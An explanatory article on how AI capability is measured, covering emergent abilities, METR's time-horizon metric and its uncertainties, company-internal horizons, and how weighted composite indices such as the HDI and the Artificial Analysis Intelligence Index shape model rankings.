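Recent experiments suggest that a single model can learn a skill suddenly even though the average over many models changes gradually. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, with 200 runs at each size that differed only in their random starting conditions. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size, as developers of large models usually must because of the cost, could see either a jump or a smooth trend by chance.

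The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss. Two clusters also appeared on MMLU among 80 partly retrained copies of a small language model from Alibaba. However, the copies in the lower cluster had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so some jumps on MMLU may come from learning how to answer rather than from gaining knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability that models gave to a single correct token during training. A jump in this measure can't come from a pass mark or from errors compounding over several tokens. The probability stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved version of a model and the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers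 copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. Larger models usually learned each skill earlier. These results are good evidence of a real internal change, but the models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

Models can learn individual skills suddenly while their benchmark scores rise gradually, because a benchmark may draw on hundreds of skills that models acquire at different points. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on 12 benchmarks, which found no sharp transitions. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models' knowledge of invented biographies changed sharply with model size and the mix of training data, even when measured by loss.

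Both sides have conceded some points. The sceptics accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly, and that continuous metrics do not always make progress predictable. Wei and colleagues, who argue for emergence, acknowledged from the start that models can improve while their scores stay flat, and that better data or training can bring an ability to smaller models. Du and colleagues went further and defined emergence by training loss instead of model size. They noted that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

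*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Finding out requires examining those mechanisms, as Baherwani and colleagues did. According to Berti and colleagues, nobody has yet done this for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

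## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizon

AI models fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, and METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on that fact. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours.

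Hours are a familiar unit on a ratio scale, but a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Much of the disagreement over METR's chart is about how to infer capability from hours.

### From passes and failures to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks behind it. From January 2026 the suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection of longer tasks called HCAST, and five are AI research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark.

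METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The web page with METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says these professionals average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

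METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve, σ. For a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

where the logarithms are natural, *h* is the model's horizon and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the success rate is 50%. At other lengths, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*α*. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model has odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a four-hour task. METR chooses the *h* and *α* that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. It does this separately for each model, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

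A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so rerunning a failed task may not help.

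METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

A horizon applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. In January 2026 notes, METR reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated that one leading model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

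### The 80% horizon and the slope

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (*h*/*t*)^*α* equal to 4 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\alpha}}$$

The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope. Here is what happens to a model with a 50% horizon of five hours:

| Slope *α* | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
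| 2 | 2 | 2 h 30 min |
| 1 | 4 | 1 h 15 min |
| 0.86 | 5 | 1 h |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 min |
| 0.5 | 16 | 19 min |

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.86. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was about eleven. When METR first tested the model in December 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

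Many readers ask why METR uses such low success rates, since few people would delegate important work to a system that fails half the time. METR agrees that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, but says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them. The formula can produce a figure without those tasks, but the figure means little because it depends so heavily on the slope. For the model with the five-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of three minutes at a slope of 1 and less than nine seconds at a slope of 0.6. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but knowing the growth rate would not show how long those horizons are today.

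The 50% and 80% figures both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements either. METR demonstrated the effect in March 2026 by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

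Careless mistakes on easy tasks can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, fitting those failures requires a flatter slope. A flatter slope also predicts more success on very long tasks, and the suite has few such tasks to correct that prediction.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After later corrections, their 50% horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. The step between them has at least four sizes:

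| Measure | Size of the step |
|---|---|
| Difference | 426 minutes, or 1.45 times the whole horizon of Opus 4.5 |
| Ratio | 2.45 times as long |
| Doublings | 1.3 |
| Raw score on the task suite | About 8 percentage points |

On a chart with a linear axis that ends at 719 minutes, this step takes up 59% of the height. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 30 seconds, the horizon of GPT-3.5, it takes up 12%. The step looks like a sudden jump on the linear chart and like a good result slightly above a straight line on the logarithmic one.

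If capability is proportional to minutes, the linear chart is right, and Opus 4.6 added more capability in a few months than all of computing had up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who used both models would describe the difference that way. The same result follows for any quantity that more than doubles in one step, because the increase is larger than the entire previous value. The result also depends on the success rate. At 80%, the time horizon grew by only about 40% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

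The same improvement looks far smaller as a raw score than as a time horizon. On METR's suite, the horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. This is largely because of how METR spaced the tasks. There are about 16 doublings between one second and 20 hours, and the tasks are spread fairly evenly over them, so each doubling contains about a sixteenth of the tasks. If scores rise by 6 points every few months, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. A chart of the score looks almost the same as a chart of the horizon on a logarithmic axis.

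METR timed people on most of the tasks and found that models' success falls steadily with the logarithm of those times, so the exponential trend is not an illusion. But the spacing between task lengths may reflect people as much as AI. When a task becomes harder for a person, the time it takes tends to multiply. A programmer may correct a typing error in one minute and need a working week, or 2,400 minutes, to find the cause of a rare crash, but few people would say that finding the cause takes 2,400 times as much ability.

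Minutes are a better unit for someone who wants to know how much paid work a model could replace, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but the relation is still loose. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. METR also cites OpenAI's finding of no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price ought to be a reasonable guide to working time, and the result remained unexplained in METR's January notes.

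### How firm the 12 hours are

METR calculates its confidence intervals, such as the 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the model's attempts at them, then refitting the curve each time. The upper end is high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures to show where its limit was. David Rein of METR stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy," as Lee reported.

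The gap between two models is somewhat less uncertain than either model's time horizon, because both models will usually do better on a sample with easier tasks. METR still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The interval covers the choice of tasks but not METR's other choices, such as how to average the testers' times. If one tester finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is 2 hours (√(1 × 4)) and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. METR estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%. If every task became 25% longer, every horizon would too, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR also leaves out testers' failed attempts. Treating a tester who gave up after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would raise the estimated task lengths further.

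The March analysis tried several other reasonable choices. Most of them shortened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Change to the method | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves relating success to task length | Up to 35% shorter |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 40% shorter (7 h 11 min) |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10–15% shorter |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | About 36% shorter (7 h 38 min), with great uncertainty |

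The last two rows both concern errors in the estimates of task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it recorded as longest, just as the top scorers on an exam probably had some luck, and this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The same errors tend to make 80% horizons too short. Correcting for them raised the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. After the correction, the model's 50% horizon was six times its 80% horizon, down from about ten times.

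Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and leaving them out changes the 50% horizon of most models by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, however, the horizon falls to 431 minutes. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays close to 293 minutes, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrinks from a factor of 2.45 to about 1.5, or from 426 minutes to about 140. The increase is then no longer larger than the entire horizon of Opus 4.5.

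Four of the five RE-Bench problems account for nearly all of this. On each of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimising something, but a few problems of one type still made up much of the apparent advance.

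*How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, describes how a developer could inflate a model's time horizon. Only 14 tasks were around two to three hours long, and a few successes on them could raise a leading model's horizon considerably. HCAST's published descriptions show the topics of these tasks, most of which are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate or buy training material on those topics without seeing the tasks. METR's comparison of public and private tasks is good at detecting memorised answers but poor at detecting this kind of preparation, which would raise scores on both. METR concedes more generally that, because developers train models heavily on problems a computer can mark, it is hard to make a test of such problems that doesn't overstate performance in real work.

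### The doubling time

METR has always put more weight on the trend than on any single horizon. In its 2025 paper, it found that the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than the two alternatives METR tried, a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates because it spans about 14 doublings, from three seconds to 12 hours. If the 12 hours should be six, there are about 13 doublings, and the average doubling time rises by only about 8%. METR makes the same argument about the bottom of the range, where it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The argument is weaker for shorter periods, which contain fewer doublings.

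In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with the present one of 228 and recalculated the trend. It had not retested the models from before 2023, so it carried over their old results for the longest period. The growth per year in this table follows from the doubling times:

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
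| Since 2019 | Enlarged | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

A writer can therefore accurately give the yearly growth in time horizons as either about fourfold or about seventeenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post published after the update, gives a figure in between for its headline, about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

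Doubling time is also an awkward unit because, as with miles per gallon, a change of the same size matters more when the number is already small. METR described the change from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress, which is roughly the percentage fall in the doubling time. But the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, and the growth factor per year rose by 50%.

The enlarged suite lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. These changes to the estimates for early and late models made the trend line steeper without any new models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different things.

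The order of the models seems to have held up better than the size of the gaps between them. METR retested 14 models on an enlarged suite of tasks, and its announcement compares the old and new estimates for seven of them, from the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. All seven stayed in the same order, but GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times on the enlarged one.

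The projected date for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original trend reached that horizon in 2030. It is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, a model would get there in early 2028 with a doubling time of 196 days, in mid-2027 with 131 days and in early 2027 with 89 days. It is also unclear what such a horizon would mean, because most month-long projects involve working with other people, which METR's tasks do not. According to the January notes, the existing tasks cannot settle whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job entirely alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

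Meanwhile, METR's shortage of long tasks had become a serious problem. The enlarged suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. If its estimates of how long the other 26 take are systematically too high or too low, the measured rate of recent growth will be wrong too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

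METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented new results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the new tests of judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

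Newsroom America also wrote that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 using the enlarged suite and models since 2023. A reader comparing the two news reports could easily conclude that AI progress had nearly doubled in speed, when much of the difference comes from the choice of starting year.

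### Horizons inside AI companies

All these figures come from tasks that METR selected. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on the tasks that their own researchers give to AI agents. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam concluded that the popular charts are badly misleading about real work, even if they are accurate about the benchmark.

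OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind the first figure, gives these success rates for two groups of research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can check Naam's figure by applying METR's formula to these rates, treating each group as a single length, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The October rates imply a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This makes a figure of the size Naam gives plausible, but the agreement is partly luck. Our calculation extends a line through two rounded figures to much shorter tasks, while Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

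The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, a rate of doubling about every 19 months. The published rates are consistent with Naam's argument that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts predict, but they also show rapid growth in the 50% horizon. The slope became flatter because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than on the shorter ones (2.9-fold).

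Another problem with comparing levels is that the nine-hour and six-hour figures are Naam's extrapolations, not METR measurements. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. These multiples do not depend on the extrapolation, but they are probably too low for a fair comparison because Mythos Preview is older than the models in the company data.

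The two sets of hours also measure different things. METR's testers come to each task without knowing the project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An experienced team member would be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of human effort rather than timed results. If those estimates assume an experienced researcher, and if the full factor of ten applies, the gaps of 33 and 41 times shrink to about three and four times.

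Success also has two definitions. An agent at OpenAI succeeds if it completes the task without human intervention, while a model in METR's tests succeeds if its work passes a check that is usually automatic. A researcher may intervene because the instructions were vague or the goal had changed. METR writes its tasks to avoid both situations, so the company data probably include more failures unrelated to the agent's ability. But an automatic check may accept work that a colleague would send back. In a separate study, METR found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

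Finally, the mix of work is different. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegate more of the hardest kind of task, the average success rate can fall even while the agents improve. METR's own results vary between fields by as much as the gap Naam found.

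The comparison supports METR's warnings against reading the chart as hours of company work. Because it uses different definitions, it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's multiples are much less reliable than the direction of the gap, since the difference in definitions alone could account for a large part of them.

OpenAI's reports also support more than one headline. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the same report showed that agents needed human intervention more than half the time on tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction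 and does not specify a success rate.

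## How a weighted composite is built: the Human Development Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

METR's chart describes success along one scale, the length of a task. Building a composite index requires deciding which measures to include, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can change the gap between two models, and can reverse their order if their scores are close.

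Statisticians faced the same decisions long before AI companies did. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a manual for building indices that rank countries. It covers, in order, the theoretical framework, variable selection, missing data, normalisation, weighting, aggregation and robustness tests. One of the best-known country indices is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990 and which combines health, education and income. A widely quoted AI equivalent is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that runs the same tests on hundreds of models.

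### Choosing the components

AI companies' published results are a poor starting point for an index, because companies rarely report the same tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the releases of only one developer, and 38.5% in a single release. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use these results more for marketing than for measurement. Their data cover only highlighted results, so they cannot show how often a company ran a test and left out a poor result.

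An outside tester can run every test on every model, but still has to choose the tests and replace them as they age. GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 were among the few benchmarks that many developers highlighted in 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the last two from its index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, has nine evaluations in four groups of equal weight:

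| Group | Evaluation | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
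| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions from many fields | 10% |

Choosing different tests for the index could greatly change the apparent gap between two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is about level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work that is not in the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 16.7%.

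Another problem is that some results are missing, because testing takes time and money. A few days after version 5 launched, Raschka (2026), an engineer who maintains a gallery of language models, found totals for only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries. Artificial Analysis publishes estimates for some models that it has not finished testing. Raschka copies those estimates, but leaves a category score blank if any result in that category is missing. Counting a missing result as zero would make an untested model look incapable.

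### Putting the components on one scale

Nobody can sensibly add years of life to dollars. The UNDP therefore converts each of the HDI's measures into a number between 0 and 1:

$$x = \frac{\text{value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is 85, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 gets 0.8. For income, the UNDP applies the formula to the logarithm of national income per person, with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $75,000. Doubling income then always adds about 0.10 to the component, whether the country goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. Without the logarithm, the first doubling would add 0.01 and the second 0.40.

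Most components of the Artificial Analysis index are already percentages. The exception is AA-Briefcase, which produces an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises when a model's work beats that of other models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison, so Elo is a form of log-odds. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,812, the highest in October, becomes 0.656. The index therefore averages a rescaled log-odds score with percentages of correct answers.

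The range from 500 to 2,500 is a convention, and a different range could reverse a ranking. Suppose an index gives equal weight to an Elo rating and a percentage. Model X has a rating of 1,800 and scores 40%, while model Y has a rating of 1,500 and scores 56%. With Artificial Analysis' range, Y leads by 53 to 52.5. With a range from 1,000 to 2,000, X leads by 60 to 53. Narrowing the range doubled the value of every Elo point, which had the same effect as giving the rating more weight.

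### Nominal weight and actual influence

In a weighted average, the gap between models *A* and *B* is the sum of their differences on each component, multiplied by the weights:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

The weights determine how much a gain on one component counts relative to a gain on another. In version 5, one percentage point on HLE-Diamond adds 0.1 points to the index, the same as about 13 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. But a component's influence on a comparison also depends on how far apart the models score on it. If every model scores 95% on a test, that test doesn't affect the ranking, even if it has half the total weight.

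Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives component scores for two models under version 4.3, in use in September 2026. Kimi K3 led by 44 to 32. Here is what six of the components added to that lead of 12 points:

| Component | Weight | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 58% | 32% | 1.3 |
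| GDP.pdf | 10% | 22% | 9% | 1.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 47% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 13% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Long-context reasoning | 5% | 89% | 77% | 0.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | 59% | 54% | 0.5 |

AutomationBench-AA had half the weight of SciCode but added more than twice as much to the lead.

A component's influence can also change abruptly when models learn to do its tasks. According to KV.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian news report, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for Kimi K3, and its index score was 11 points higher. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 5.3 of those 11 points. Someone who read only the total might conclude that the model had improved broadly by that amount.

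The OECD's handbook covers several ways to set weights, including factor analysis, points allocated by experts, and public opinion. None of them is neutral, because how much a gain on one component should offset a loss on another depends on what the user needs. Artificial Analysis accepts this for specialised uses and also publishes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own mix of tests, as its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains.

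### Arithmetic and geometric means

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three components. Since then it has been the geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}, \qquad \text{geometric} = \sqrt[3]{x_1x_2x_3}$$

The geometric mean gives lower scores to countries with uneven results:

| Components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
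| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The uneven country in the first row scores higher than the even country in the second under the old rule, the arithmetic mean, but lower under the new rule, the geometric mean. The last two rows show the uneven country after either its weakest component or one of its strongest improves by 0.1. The arithmetic mean rises equally in both cases, but the geometric mean rises almost three times as much when the weakest component improves.

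Supporters of the change argued that good schools should not fully compensate for early death. But the economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula puts a low value on longer lives in poor countries. Suppose two countries each score 0.6 on both health and education, and life expectancy rises by 6.5 years in each, adding 0.1 to the health component. If one country's income component is 0.9, its HDI rises by 0.036. If the other's is 0.2, its HDI rises by only 0.022. Under the arithmetic mean, each would have gained 0.033.

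The Artificial Analysis index is an arithmetic mean, so a strong result can fully make up for a weak one. Mistral Large 4, a French model in Raschka's gallery, scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge and reasoning. The arithmetic mean is about 26, matching its official total, and the geometric mean would be about 24. A model that scored 25 in every group would rank below Mistral Large 4 on the arithmetic mean but above it on the geometric mean. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an AI index that uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. With a geometric mean, however, a single score of zero reduces the whole index to zero, and very hard benchmarks often produce zeros.

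Fleming and Wallace gave another argument for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper on comparing the speed of computers. Testers often divided each computer's running times by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. Suppose computer A runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 40, while computer B takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to A, the times for B are 2 and 0.5, an average of 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. Relative to B, the times for A are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

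Some AI comparisons still average ratios. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives the best result of each era 100 points on each of four benchmarks, scores other models relative to it and takes the arithmetic mean. The open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. In such an index, a new model can reverse the order of two others whose own results have not changed. Suppose that X scores 50 and 30 on two tests, Y scores 40 and 45, and the best results are 50 and 60. Y leads by 77.5 to 75. If a new model then raises the best result on the second test to 100, X leads by 65 to 62.5. Under the geometric mean, Y would lead in both cases.

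The geometric mean is not always the better choice. Computer B finishes both programs in a total of 40 seconds and computer A in 50, so B is faster for anyone who needs to run each program once, but their geometric means are equal. Changing the units of one component never alters a ranking by geometric mean, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, but moving the component's zero can. The HDI ranking can therefore depend on the choice of 20 years as the minimum life expectancy. A ranking by arithmetic mean can change with the size of a component's unit but not with the position of its zero.

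### From 3 points to 12

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth, with 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56) and Meta's Muse Wonder Full (56). KV.by reported that the gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models would shrink from 12 points to 3 once the weights were public.

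Four days later, version 5 of the index put the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro back at 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* still showed a score of 46 under a minor update. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had not been among the three models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, led it by 11 points under version 5.

Published component scores account for most of the new gap:

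| Component | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five | 50% | | | About 1 or less |

The limit for FrontierCode comes from the best result of any open-weight model, 28%. The last row is the remainder of the 12 points and could be off by about a point because Artificial Analysis rounds the totals.

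All four components in the upper rows were new to the index or replaced easier versions in October. The other five, which stayed with at most minor revisions, carry half the weight and account for almost none of the gap. On one of these, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3.1 Pro in the lead with 67%, but KV.by reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the two are best regarded as level. Artificial Analysis had also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work with a weight of 10%, on which KV.by put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 20 Elo points behind.

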